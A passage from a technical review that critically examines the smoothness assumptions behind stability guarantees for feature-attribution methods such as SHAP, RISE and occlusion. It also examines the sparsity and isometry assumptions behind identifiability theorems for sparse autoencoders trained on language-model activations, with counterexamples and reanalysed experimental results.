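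Attribution methods compare a model's scores with different features hidden. If small changes to the input can change the score only slightly, two similar inputs have similar scores at every mask, and their attributions must also be close. Stability theorems therefore assume that the model has a small Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. This has to be true of masked inputs too, because the attributions are computed from them. (Theorems about training often assume that the loss is smooth, which is a different assumption.)

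### From smooth predictions to stable scores

Khan and colleagues use a version of the assumption that allows exceptions. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz if, for two inputs drawn from the data that are at most $r$ apart,

$$P\bigl(|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|_p\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of nearby pairs allowed to break the rule, and $p$ sets the distance measure ($p=2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance). Explainer astuteness, the corresponding property of an explanation method, is the probability that the attributions of two nearby inputs differ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs. An astuteness of 1 means that every nearby pair meets this bound.

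By the theorem for SHAP, if the model is smooth with constant $L$, astuteness is high for $\lambda=2\sqrt[p]{d}\,L$, where $d$ is the number of features. The proof assumes that hidden features are replaced with zeros. A feature's SHAP score is a weighted average, over masks, of the model's output with the feature minus its output without it. Moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes each of these two outputs by at most $L\,\|x-x'\|_p$, since setting the same features to zero in both inputs can't move them further apart. Their difference therefore changes by at most $2L\,\|x-x'\|_p$, and so does the average, because the Shapley weights add up to 1. Since this bound holds for each of the $d$ SHAP scores, the whole list of scores moves by at most $2\sqrt[p]{d}\,L\,\|x-x'\|_p$.

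For example, if two loan applicants are 0.1 apart on rescaled income and debt, and the model has $L=0.5$, their predictions differ by at most 0.05 at every mask. Each SHAP score therefore differs by at most 0.10, and the pair of scores by at most 0.14.

An explanation method can be unstable even when the model is smooth. For example, LIME can sort the values of tabular features into bins, and two nearly identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge may then get completely different explanations.

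### Smooth on real inputs, rough on masked ones

The weak step in the proof is applying smoothness measured on real inputs to masked ones. Khan and colleagues try to justify this step with a lemma that smoothness also holds on masked inputs, except with a failure probability $\beta$ that may be larger than $\alpha$. They add that $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ if real inputs rarely contain exact zeros. But in proving the lemma, they define $\beta$ as the share of masked points whose unmasked versions violate smoothness, and never consider how the model behaves at the masked points themselves.

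As a counterexample, suppose every applicant in a bank's data has some debt, and the model gives a score of 0.5 whenever debt is above zero. If debt is exactly zero, the score is 1 when income is an odd number of dollars and 0 when it is even. The model is constant on real applicants, so it is perfectly smooth there and $\alpha$ is zero. SHAP with zeros gives an applicant with an odd income 0.5 for income and 0 for debt, but gives an applicant who earns one dollar more 0 for income and 0.5 for debt. By the lemma, no pairs should be unstable, but about half are. Adding one debt-free applicant in a million to the data would hardly change $\alpha$.

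The example shows that Khan and colleagues' theorem for methods that hide one feature at a time, such as occlusion, is false as stated. They say the theorem needs no extra assumption about masked inputs, but in the proof they assume, "without loss of generality", that the full prediction changes at least as much as the masked one. In the example, the full prediction doesn't change at all, while the prediction with debt hidden changes by 1. Occlusion gives debt a score of −0.5 when income is odd and +0.5 when it is even.

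The proof would have another gap even if networks were usually smooth on masked inputs. It replaces every term in the Shapley average with the largest one, so it needs smoothness at all the masks at once. Ten features give 1,024 masks, so if each mask were rough for a different 0.1% of pairs, almost every pair could be rough at some mask. The average might still be stable, but this proof would not show it.

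Measuring smoothness on masked pairs would fix the problem and requires only more queries. The theorem is correct if the model is smooth at every mask, and Khan and colleagues prove their result for RISE only in the case without exceptions. RISE scores a feature by the model's average output when the feature is kept, without subtracting anything, so its factor is $\sqrt[p]{d}\,L$ instead of $2\sqrt[p]{d}\,L$.

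### A constant for every possible input

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, avoid the problem by assuming that one constant $L$ applies to every pair of possible inputs, real or not. This assumption includes masked inputs and lets them treat several removal operators. With fixed replacement values or the interventional value function, two inputs get the same replacements for their hidden features. Each pair of completed inputs is then no further apart than the originals, so the masked score has the same constant $L$.

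The observational value function needs two more assumptions, because its replacements depend on the kept features. If most people who earn just under 30,000 dollars are students with large loans and most who earn just over it are not, a small change in income across that line changes the debts that the function fills in. Lin and colleagues therefore assume that predictions never exceed $B$ in size, where $B$ is 1 for probabilities. They also assume that the distribution of the hidden features changes by at most $M$ per unit of change in the kept ones. They measure this change by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The constant then becomes $L+2BM$.

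For two standardised normal features with correlation $\rho$, their formula gives

$$M=\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

Independent features have $M=0$. At $\rho=0.8$, $M$ is 1.05, so the constant rises from $L$ to $L+2.1$. If one feature is a copy of the other, the formula gives infinity. This is partly because the proof is loose, since Lin and colleagues found only finite changes when they tested that case on a small logistic regression. The measured changes were still largest for the observational version.

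Their final bound for SHAP with the other removal operators is $2\sqrt d\,L$ in Euclidean distance, the same as Khan and colleagues' bound. They call the assumption of a global constant mild, because most architectures are built from layers that each have one. But the guarantee depends on the size of the constant, and that argument allows nearly any finite value.

### What the bound means for an image

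MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 784 pixels. The square root of 784 is 28, so the guarantee allows two images at distance $D$ to have SHAP explanations up to $56LD$ apart. If the output is a probability, each pixel's score lies between −1 and 1, so two explanations can't be more than $2\times28=56$ apart even without any smoothness. The guarantee therefore adds no information once $LD$ reaches 1.

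The true range is much smaller, because the scores of different pixels can't change by the maximum at the same time. Let $w(S)$ be the change in the model's score between the two images when only the pixels in $S$ are kept, and suppose $|w(S)| \le \varepsilon$ for every $S$. A pixel's SHAP score changes by nearly $2\varepsilon$ only if $w(S)$ is $+\varepsilon$ for almost every mask that keeps the pixel and $-\varepsilon$ for almost every mask that hides it. The other pixels' scores then stay almost unchanged.

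A short calculation makes this precise. (It is an original derivation, not a published result.) Take any numbers $u_1,\dots,u_d$ whose squares add up to 1. The change in the scores along the direction $u$ is

$$\sum_i u_i\bigl(\Phi_i(x)-\Phi_i(x')\bigr)=\sum_{S\neq\emptyset}\frac{w(S)}{\binom{d}{|S|}}\bigl(\bar u_S-\bar u_{\text{hidden}}\bigr),$$

where $\bar u_S$ is the average of $u$ over the kept pixels and $\bar u_{\text{hidden}}$ its average over the hidden ones, or zero if none are hidden. For random sets of $s$ pixels, the root-mean-square difference between the two averages is at most $\sqrt{d/((d-1)s(d-s))}$. Adding this up over all sizes from 1 to $d-1$, and including the small term for the complete image, gives a total below $\pi$ for any number of pixels. The explanations therefore differ by less than $\pi\varepsilon$, and for 784 pixels by at most $3.04\varepsilon$.

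A probability can't change by more than 1, so two SHAP explanations of the same digit class are never more than 3.04 apart. The published bound of $56LD$ is therefore informative only when $LD$ is below 0.054, or about five percentage points of probability. Even then it may not be useful, because an explanation that divides a total score of 0.9 equally among 100 pixels has a length of only 0.09. The published bound guarantees that this explanation moves by less than its own length only if $LD$ is below 0.0016, while the sharper bound guarantees it if $LD$ is below 0.03.

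For occlusion, the factor of 56 can't be lowered without further assumptions. If the full prediction rises by $\varepsilon$ and every prediction with one pixel hidden falls by $\varepsilon$, all 784 scores change by $2\varepsilon$. RISE reaches its factor of 28 more easily, because if every masked prediction rises by $\varepsilon$, so does every score. SHAP subtracts one masked prediction from another, so most of such a shift cancels.

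### Predicted and measured astuteness

Khan and colleagues compared their predictions with measurements on seven datasets. Three were simulated, two were tables describing rice grains and telescope signals, and two were the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10. On each dataset they trained networks with two and four layers, a linear classifier and a support vector machine. They explained the models' predictions with SHAP, RISE and CXPlain, a method based on removing single features. They counted two inputs as nearby if the distance between them was less than the median distance between training points.

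For values of $L$ between 0 and 1, they estimated how many nearby pairs satisfied the smoothness condition, then used the theorems to calculate a predicted minimum for astuteness. They summarised the predicted and measured curves by the area under each, which can be at most 1. The results for the two-layer networks were as follows.

| Data | Predicted minimum | SHAP | RISE | CXPlain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
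| Orange skin (simulated) | 0.369 | 0.954 | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Nonlinear additive (simulated) | 0.618 | 0.978 | 0.909 | 0.936 |
| Switch (simulated) | 0.945 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.948 |
| Rice | 0.803 | 0.962 | 0.886 | 0.974 |
| Telescope | 0.637 | 0.962 | 0.863 | 0.954 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.661 | 0.994 | 0.898 | 0.998 |
| MNIST | 0.553 | 0.994 | 0.853 | 0.998 |

The measured value was above the prediction in all 84 combinations of dataset, classifier and method, by between 0.003 and 0.761. (For rice, the paper also lists the gaps separately, and they don't match its table. The listed gap for SHAP is 0.249, but the table implies 0.159.) These results agree with the theorems but are a weak test of them. The reported measured values are all above 0.81, while the predictions range from 0.18 to 0.95, so most of the predictions could hardly have failed. The experiment also measured smoothness only on real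 inputs, and the bound is so loose that roughness at masked inputs could go unnoticed.

RISE was consistently less stable than SHAP, even though RISE's published factor is half as large as SHAP's. The sharper calculation fits this result better because it gives SHAP a much smaller factor than RISE.

The radius is so large that the measurements barely test near-identical inputs. The orange skin data have ten independent standard normal features, so the radius, which is the median distance between points, is about 4.3. Only about one in 75,000 of the pairs within that radius are less than 1 apart. A test set of 1,000 points, the size Khan and colleagues used for simulated data, would contain about three such pairs. An explanation method could therefore fail on every pair of almost identical inputs without visibly lowering its measured astuteness.

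In another experiment, Khan and colleagues limited the Lipschitz constant of each layer during training. Stronger limits made the explanations more astute for the same $\lambda$. The strongest limit reduced test accuracy from 97.6% to 80.9% on MNIST and from 49.7% to 32.8% on CIFAR-10, while a weaker one reduced it by less than one percentage point on each. But part of the gain in astuteness may only reflect a change of scale. Dividing a model's outputs by ten also divides its SHAP scores by ten, which makes the explanations more astute without changing which features matter. Measuring changes in the scores relative to the scores' average size would remove this effect.

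To check their predictions, Khan and colleagues had to measure astuteness directly. Anyone who can compute explanations for a sample of similar inputs can do the same, and then doesn't need the theorem to estimate how often explanations are unstable. The theorem is more useful as a reason to train smoother models. Lin and colleagues found a similar benefit from weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower the Lipschitz constant. On wine-quality data and MNIST, networks trained with more weight decay had SHAP values that changed less when the input changed. (A technique called multiplicative smoothing instead enforces stability by modifying the model.)

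### Estimating the constant of a real network

A guarantee for every possible input needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the methods for finding one. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, and even approximating it is hard if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true. One method, LipMIP, computes it exactly for networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero) on a bounded set of inputs, but takes far more computation than approximate methods.

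The simplest upper bound multiplies the constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), this product is arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but it can be overly conservative. The product is too high when the direction one layer stretches most is not the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies $x_1$ by 10 and $x_2$ by 0.1, and the next multiplies $x_1$ by 0.1 and $x_2$ by 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

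The error compounds with depth. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid activation, whose true constant is ¼. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, that mistake inflates the bound by a factor of about a million. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, raise the block's bound by 1. A network with 48 such blocks, each with a constant of 1 before the addition, gets a bound of $2^{48}$, or about 280 trillion.

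Tighter methods include SeqLip, which accounts for how the directions of neighbouring layers line up, and LipSDP, which turns the problem into a convex optimisation. LipSDP gives stronger guarantees but requires much more computation. CLEVER samples gradients near an input and extrapolates to their maximum. Luo and colleagues describe its estimates as scalable and often tight, but it gives no certificate.

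*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that sampling gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, namely the largest ratio of output change to input change found in the sample. If moving an image by 0.5 changes a probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the constant is at least 1.6, and any claim that it is 1 is false. But finding only smaller ratios cannot confirm such a claim. The probabilistic version is easier to support, because the $3/n$ rule puts an upper limit on the failure rate, provided that the sample includes the masks the theorem uses.

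The upper and lower bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant can be far apart. In one experiment in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), multiplying the layers' constants gave an upper bound of 727, while the largest sampled value gave a lower bound of 19.28. The paper calls the sampled value the actual constant, but the true constant could be anywhere between the two. Even if it were 19.28, the published bound for SHAP on a 784-pixel image would be too loose to guarantee anything for two images 0.003 or more apart.

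### Attention

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, don't meet the assumption of Lin and colleagues in their standard form. Their self-attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average of transformed vectors from the whole sequence, and the weights themselves depend on the vectors. In a one-dimensional example, let the tokens be 0, $R$ and $-R$, with all the layer's parameters set to 1. The weights of the average are proportional to the exponentials of the products between tokens. The token at 0 gives every token equal weight, so its output is 0. Moving it slightly towards $R$ shifts weight from $-R$ to $R$, and the output changes at a rate of

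$$\frac{2R^2+1}{3}.$$

This is 67 for $R=10$ and 6,667 for $R=100$. Since $R$ can be as large as we like, no constant works for all inputs.

*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) observes that the inputs to attention are bounded in practice, because transformers normalise each token's vector first. It proves that the Lipschitz constant of a self-attention layer on bounded tokens grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. But this bound doesn't cover the normalisation step, which greatly magnifies changes in very small vectors because it divides each vector by a measure of its size.

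They also measured the steepness of attention layers at particular inputs, using passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In the language model BERT, the steepness grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, more slowly than the worst-case rate of $\sqrt n$. Inputs they constructed to be difficult produced $\sqrt n$ growth. In a trained GPT-2, the steepness sometimes grew even faster, apparently because the token vectors were larger in longer passages. If the BERT trend continued, going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would make a layer about three times as steep, compared with ten times at the worst-case rate.

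Another approach is to limit the Lipschitz constant during training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports a transformer with 145 million parameters and a constant certified to be below 10, but its accuracy on internet text was only 21%. Matching the baseline model's 39.4% raised the certified upper bound to $10^{264}$. That network's true constant may be far smaller, but a stability theorem that relies on this bound can't guarantee anything useful about the network's explanations.

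## Do language models meet the assumptions for recovering sparse features?

Monotonicity and smoothness are about how a model's output responds to its input. Sparse autoencoders depend on an assumption about the activations inside the model, which is that each activation is a sum of a few feature directions, one for each concept present. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give the example of a model that has to predict the word "burglary". It could do so from an activation that adds a direction for "muddy footprint" to a direction for "broken window". In symbols, an activation $x$ with $N$ dimensions is

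$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are directions of length 1 and at most $k$ of the coefficients $z_i$ are nonzero. There are usually more directions than dimensions. Chen and colleagues also require the coefficients to be positive or zero, because the opposite of a concept's direction would often mean something contradictory.

An SAE has to recover the directions (its dictionary) and the coefficients (its code) from the activations alone. An identifiability theorem gives conditions under which only one dictionary and one set of codes fit the activations, apart from trivial changes such as the order of the features. Without such a theorem, the dictionary a researcher finds may be one of many equally good descriptions. Identifiability doesn't guarantee that training will find that dictionary and those codes, so Chen and colleagues also prove that their own training algorithm recovers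 every feature if the activations follow their model and some further conditions hold.

### When only one sparse code fits

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,1)$ and $c=(0.6,0.8)$. The activation $(0.6,0.8)$ equals both $c$ and $0.6a+0.8b$. If at most one feature can be active at a time, $c$ is the only valid code. If two can be active, some activations have more than one valid code. For example, $(1.6,0.8)$ equals both $a+c$ and $1.6a+0.8b$.

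The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. In general, if the spark is greater than $2k$, no activation has two different codes with $k$ or fewer active features. If $z$ and $z'$ were two such codes, their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries and the dictionary would map it to zero. Some set of at most $2k$ directions would then be linearly dependent, which contradicts the condition on the spark. In the example the spark is 3, which guarantees uniqueness for one active feature but not for two.

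*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) uses the spark condition in a theorem about classifiers. If the labels depend on sparse hidden variables and the classifier is trained to the optimum, its activations preserve enough information to recover those variables. Recovering them is easier when the dictionary is known. In simulations, supervised sparse decoding was nearly perfect. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one variable was active, and did worse when more were active.

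Finding the spark of a large dictionary requires checking an enormous number of combinations, so theorems often use other conditions. The usual ones are below, where $S$ and $S'$ are the sets of features active on two inputs.

| Assumption | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | $\lVert z\rVert_0\le k$ | At most $k$ features are active on any input |
| Low coherence | $\mu=\max_{i\ne j}\lvert\langle d_i,d_j\rangle\rvert<\frac{1}{2k-1}$ | No two directions are too similar |
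| Restricted isometry | $(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$ for every sparse $z$ | Any small set of directions is close to perpendicular |
| Varied co-occurrence | For every $i$, some inputs have $S\cap S'=\{i\}$ | Each feature appears in company that does not otherwise overlap |

### A check that needs no data

The coherence condition guarantees a large enough spark. Take any $2k$ directions and write their inner products in a matrix. The diagonal entries are 1 and the others are at most $\mu$ in size. If the $2k-1$ other entries in each row add up to less than 1, the matrix is invertible and the directions are independent. Codes are therefore unique whenever $(2k-1)\mu<1$, or equivalently

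$$k<\tfrac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right).$$

But $\mu$ cannot be as small as we like, because there isn't room for many nearly perpendicular directions in a limited number of dimensions. The matrix of inner products between all $K$ directions has trace $K$ and at most $N$ nonzero eigenvalues, so the squares of its eigenvalues add up to at least $K^2/N$. This sum equals the sum of all the squared inner products, which is at most $K+K(K-1)\mu^2$. Solving for $\mu$ gives the Welch bound:

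$$\mu\ge\sqrt{\frac{K-N}{N(K-1)}}.$$

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 4,096 directions on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. For these sizes, the Welch bound gives a coherence of at least 0.0325, so the uniqueness condition can hold for at most 15 active features. Nelson and colleagues used 40, so their SAEs fail the condition whatever directions they learned. An SAE of this size with 32 active features would fail it too. With 40 active features in 768 dimensions, a dictionary could have no more than 875 directions and still meet the condition.

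A dictionary that fails this check can still have unique codes, because the coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary. If we draw the 4,096 directions at random, the most similar pair will typically have a cosine of about 0.19, so the condition guarantees unique codes only for up to three active features. Yet any 768 of the directions are linearly independent with probability 1, so the spark is 769 and codes are unique with up to 384 active features.

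That uniqueness applies only to exact sums, whereas SAEs always leave some error. If two very different codes produced activations that differed by less than the error, we could not distinguish the codes from the data. Restricted isometry rules this out. Two codes with 40 active features each differ in at most 80 entries, so if the isometry condition holds for all sets of 80 directions, the two activations differ by at least $\sqrt{1-\delta}$ times the distance between the codes. But a dictionary of 4,096 directions contains more than $10^{169}$ sets of 80, too many to check.

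### A theorem about two training runs

Nelson and colleagues make the isometry condition measurable by requiring it only for combinations of features that occur in the data. Given two inputs, they require the directions of the features active on either one to satisfy the condition with some $\delta<1$.

Their theorem gives conditions under which two independently trained SAEs will learn the same features. Researchers can check whether they do without knowing the true features. If the two SAEs learn different features, at least one has not recovered the true ones, but both could also be wrong in the same way, like the two invalid instruments in the training course example.

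Besides this isometry condition and varied co-occurrence, the theorem assumes that activations have bounded length and that the coefficients of any $k$ features active together vary in $k$ independent ways. A constant $\zeta$ measures how much they vary. Finally, the reconstruction error on every input must be at most

$$\epsilon\le\frac{\zeta(1-\delta)\alpha}{8\sqrt k\,(\alpha+2)},\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^2}.$$

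Under these assumptions, we can match the directions of the two dictionaries one to one, up to sign, so that each matched pair differs by at most

$$2\left(1+\frac2\alpha\right)\frac{2\sqrt k\,\epsilon}{\zeta\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

The codes also match, with a difference that shrinks to zero as $\epsilon$ does.

The proof uses the fact that each set of active features spans a flat region, such as a plane if two features are active. If enough varied activations lie close to one plane of the first SAE and one plane of the second, the two planes must nearly coincide. Two planes in the first SAE that share one feature meet in a line along that feature's direction. The corresponding planes in the second SAE must meet in nearly the same line, so the two SAEs agree on the direction. If two features always appeared together, we could recover their plane from the data but not the direction of either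 feature.

### Testing the theorem's assumptions

Hierarchies of concepts can violate the assumption of varied co-occurrence. If "golden retriever" is never active without "dog", any two inputs that share "golden retriever" also share "dog", so the assumption fails. An SAE could then replace the direction for "golden retriever" with the sum of both directions and use one active feature instead of two. Anyone with an SAE's codes can check for this by looking for features that are active only when some other feature is. Nelson and colleagues report no such measurement.

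The paper's original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak for its proof. Nelson and colleagues discovered this after the paper was accepted, when they used the AI model GPT-6 Astra to help translate the main arguments into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The assumption required a varied batch of inputs that share a set of active features in the first SAE, but the proof works only if the same inputs also share a set in the second SAE. The translation also showed that two of the paper's other requirements were unnecessary.

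The repaired assumption is that, for each set of features active together, the coefficients fill some region, with a positive probability of landing in any part of it that has positive volume. No language model strictly satisfies this, because there are only countably many possible texts and therefore countably many possible activations. Removing those points from the region leaves its volume unchanged but reduces its probability to zero. The violation may be harmless, because the proof needs only $k$ sufficiently varied inputs that share a set of active features in both SAEs, and researchers could look for such inputs directly.

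Nelson and colleagues think the assumption would otherwise fail only in pathological cases, such as when an SAE uses $k$ active features to describe activations that vary in fewer than $k$ ways. Such cases may not be so unusual with 40 active features, since the assumption then requires activations that share the same set of active features to vary in 40 independent ways.

The requirement on reconstruction error fails by a wide margin, according to a calculation made for this report. Nelson and colleagues scale every activation to length 1, so the constant $\zeta$ can't exceed $(1+\epsilon)/\sqrt{1-\delta}$, the greatest length a code can have. Substituting this maximum into the formula, with $k=40$ and the most favourable $\delta$, gives $\epsilon\le0.0067$. An SAE may therefore miss at most about 0.0045% of the squared length of any activation. The best of their SAEs on Pythia missed 14.8%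 on average. The value of $\zeta$ that the proof guarantees is also far smaller than the maximum used here, because the proof divides by the number of possible sets of 40 features, about $10^{96}$.

### Agreement between runs

The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for these SAEs, but they could still learn the same features as one another. In an earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For SAEs with 131,000 directions, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Chen and colleagues cite this result as a weakness of TopK, a popular type of SAE that keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Others have argued that TopK dictionaries are fairly stable.

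Nelson and colleagues prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary would not be enough to determine which features are active. Their construction puts four directions in one plane, such as $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0.894,0.447)$ and $(0.447,0.894)$. The activation $(1,1)$ is the sum of the first pair, each with coefficient 1, and also of the second pair, each with coefficient 0.745. Two SAEs could therefore share this dictionary and reconstruct every activation equally well, yet activate different features.

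This result shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that training produces them. The dictionary in the proof is extreme because all its directions lie in a $k$-dimensional space. With $k=40$, it would leave out 728 of Pythia's 768 dimensions. Experiments are needed to determine whether real SAEs have unstable codes.

Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs several times with different seeds and matched directions between each pair of dictionaries. They compared TopK with three variants. AbsTopK keeps the $k$ coefficients with the largest absolute values, so it can keep negative ones. iSAE adds a penalty for departures from isometry, and iSAE-ME also computes the code in five steps instead of one. Each synthetic data point was an exact sum of 40 of 4,096 random directions. In the table, overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

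| Data | SAE | Squared error | Departure from isometry | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
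| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, iSAE-ME was almost perfectly stable even though its error was at least ten times what the theorem allows. The theorem's conditions are therefore much stricter than necessary, at least for data like these. TopK did poorly partly because the test used coefficients that could be negative, so it would have needed two opposite directions for every true one.

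On Pythia, two TopK runs had an overlap of 0.398, which means they agreed on roughly 23 of the 40 active features. AbsTopK raised this to about 31. Adding the isometry penalty then reduced it to about 28, even though the dictionary came closer to satisfying the theorem's condition. iSAE-ME had a smaller error and better isometry than TopK, both of which should help according to the theorem, but its overlap was slightly lower. It was more stable than TopK when measured by the numerical difference between codes. On DINOv2, an image model, the isometry penalty raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585, while iSAE-ME had the lowest overlap, at 0.356.

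Nelson and colleagues blame the encoder and its training for most of the remaining instability. To separate the encoder's effect from the dictionary's, they computed codes with a standard algorithm that picks directions one at a time. With this algorithm, the isometry penalty raised the overlap on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.472. This supports the theorem's basic idea that better isometry makes codes more stable, but the codes from the SAE's own encoder did not become more stable.

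The synthetic results also provide a rare test that could give evidence against sparsity. When the activations were sums of 40 out of 4,096 random directions, iSAE-ME missed 0.1% of their squared length. It missed 4% when the directions were clustered and 14.8% on Pythia's activations. Pythia's activations therefore probably aren't sums of 40 out of 4,096 well-spread directions, since iSAE-ME should have reconstructed such sums almost perfectly. They could still be sparse sums with more directions or more active features. The error of an ordinary SAE would not have revealed this, because TopK missed 44.7% of the exactly sparse data but only 16.6% of Pythia's activations.

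Instability had little effect on at least one practical task. When Nelson and colleagues tested how well the SAEs recovered concepts chosen in advance, accuracy was between 90.6% and 90.9% for all four types.

### What the isometry measurement can miss

The measure in the table is easy to compute. For a set $S$ of directions whose matrix of inner products has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, it is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_i(\lambda_i-1)^2.$$

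This equals the sum of a direction's squared cosines with the others in the set, averaged over the set. Nelson and colleagues choose the 80 directions with the largest coefficients before the SAE discards any, because these are the most likely to interfere with each other. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average would be $79/768$, or about 0.10. The TopK dictionary for Pythia scored 0.183, so the directions it uses together are further from perpendicular than random ones. The penalty only lowers the score to about the random level.

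A low score doesn't show that the theorem's assumption holds, because the score is an average and the assumption limits the largest deviation. Suppose 80 directions are random except that two are identical. The score rises only from 0.10 to 0.13, still well below TopK's 0.183. But one of the two identical directions' coefficients can increase while the other decreases by the same amount, leaving the activation unchanged, so $\delta$ is at least 1 and the assumption fails. The score would have to be below about 0.013 to guarantee $\delta<1$ by itself. Computing the largest and smallest eigenvalues for each set would be a more direct test, and it takes little compute for matrices of this size.

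### Testing an SAE against itself

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked the assumptions of their recovery theorem in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*. They trained an SAE with 2,048 directions on activations from a small reasoning model, using one activation per reasoning step, and looked for directions behind behaviours such as reflection, in which the model re-examines earlier steps. By their theorem, the SAE recovers the true directions if the coherence $\mu$ is below 1, every active coefficient is at least some minimum size, and $k<c/\mu$, where $c$ is a "universal constant" whose value they don't give.

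The true dictionary cannot be observed, so Zhang and colleagues measured the coherence of the SAE's own dictionary and the number of features active in its codes. They found both within the theorem's limits and took this as support for the assumptions.

It is hard to see what result could have counted against these assumptions. The coherence is below 1 unless two directions are exactly parallel, and the sparsity condition can't be tested without a value for $c$. With 40 active features and a coherence of 0.5, for example, the dictionary passes if $c$ is 21 and fails if $c$ is 1. The proof requires $(2k-1)\mu<1$, the same condition as before, so checking whether the measured $k$ and $\mu$ satisfy it would have been a real test. At a coherence of 0.5, it allows only one active feature. The model's activations have 1,536 dimensions, so by the Welch bound, even a dictionary of 2,048 directions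 with the lowest possible coherence would allow at most 39 active features.

Stating the constant would not fix the other weakness, which is that training the SAE shapes the quantities being measured. Training penalizes each active feature, so the SAE's codes will tend to be sparse whether or not the model's features are. Training can also hide a violation of low coherence. Suppose two true directions have a cosine of 0.95. An SAE could merge them into one direction halfway between and lose only 2.5% of the squared length whenever either is active. The merge would remove the similar pair, so the SAE's dictionary would have low coherence even though the true one does not. Zhang and colleagues argue that the low reconstruction error makes the SAE a reliable proxy, but in this example the error is low even though the SAE misrepresents the coherence of the true features.

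A placebo test would show whether the check can detect when sparse features are absent. Researchers could generate random activations with the same averages and correlations as the real ones but no sparse features, train an SAE on them in the same way and apply the same check. If the random activations pass too, a pass on the real ones is not evidence of sparse features.

The proof also needs all active coefficients to have about the same size, which the theorem doesn't state. Suppose two perpendicular features are active, with coefficients of 10 and 1. An inactive direction with a cosine of 0.2 to the large feature and 0 to the small one has an inner product of 2 with the activation, while the small active feature has an inner product of only 1. No threshold on these inner products can select both active features and leave out the inactive one, although $(2k-1)\mu$ is only 0.6. The last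 step of the proof also has a gap. The theorem claims recovery at any local optimum of training, but the proof only compares the true dictionary's loss with that of other dictionaries, which doesn't rule out a wrong dictionary that no small change can improve.

The paper's strongest evidence doesn't depend on the theorem. Zhang and colleagues changed the activations along the reflection direction while the model solved competition mathematics problems. The number of reflection steps was 90.5 without intervention, 58.6 under the strongest suppression, and 166.9 under the strongest amplification. This shows that the direction influences reflection, but not that it is one of the model's own units, since any direction that overlaps enough with the relevant ones could have a similar effect.

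Zhou and Klindt test a consequence of their theory rather than its assumptions. If neurons that respond to a single concept have recovered real variables in the data, other models trained on similar data should have matching neurons. They scored how interpretable each neuron was and how strongly its activity correlated with that of its best match in another model. In all twelve ordered pairs of four image models, more interpretable neurons had closer matches. The pattern was weaker among three language models, and in recordings from two macaques the correlations were small and not statistically significant. The prediction could have failed, but the results have other possible explanations. A neuron that detects something simple, such as the colour red, might be both easy to interpret and common across models even if activations are not sparse sums. Zhou and Klindt acknowledge that data may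 never settle whether a true sparse process exists.

### Making the hypothesis falsifiable

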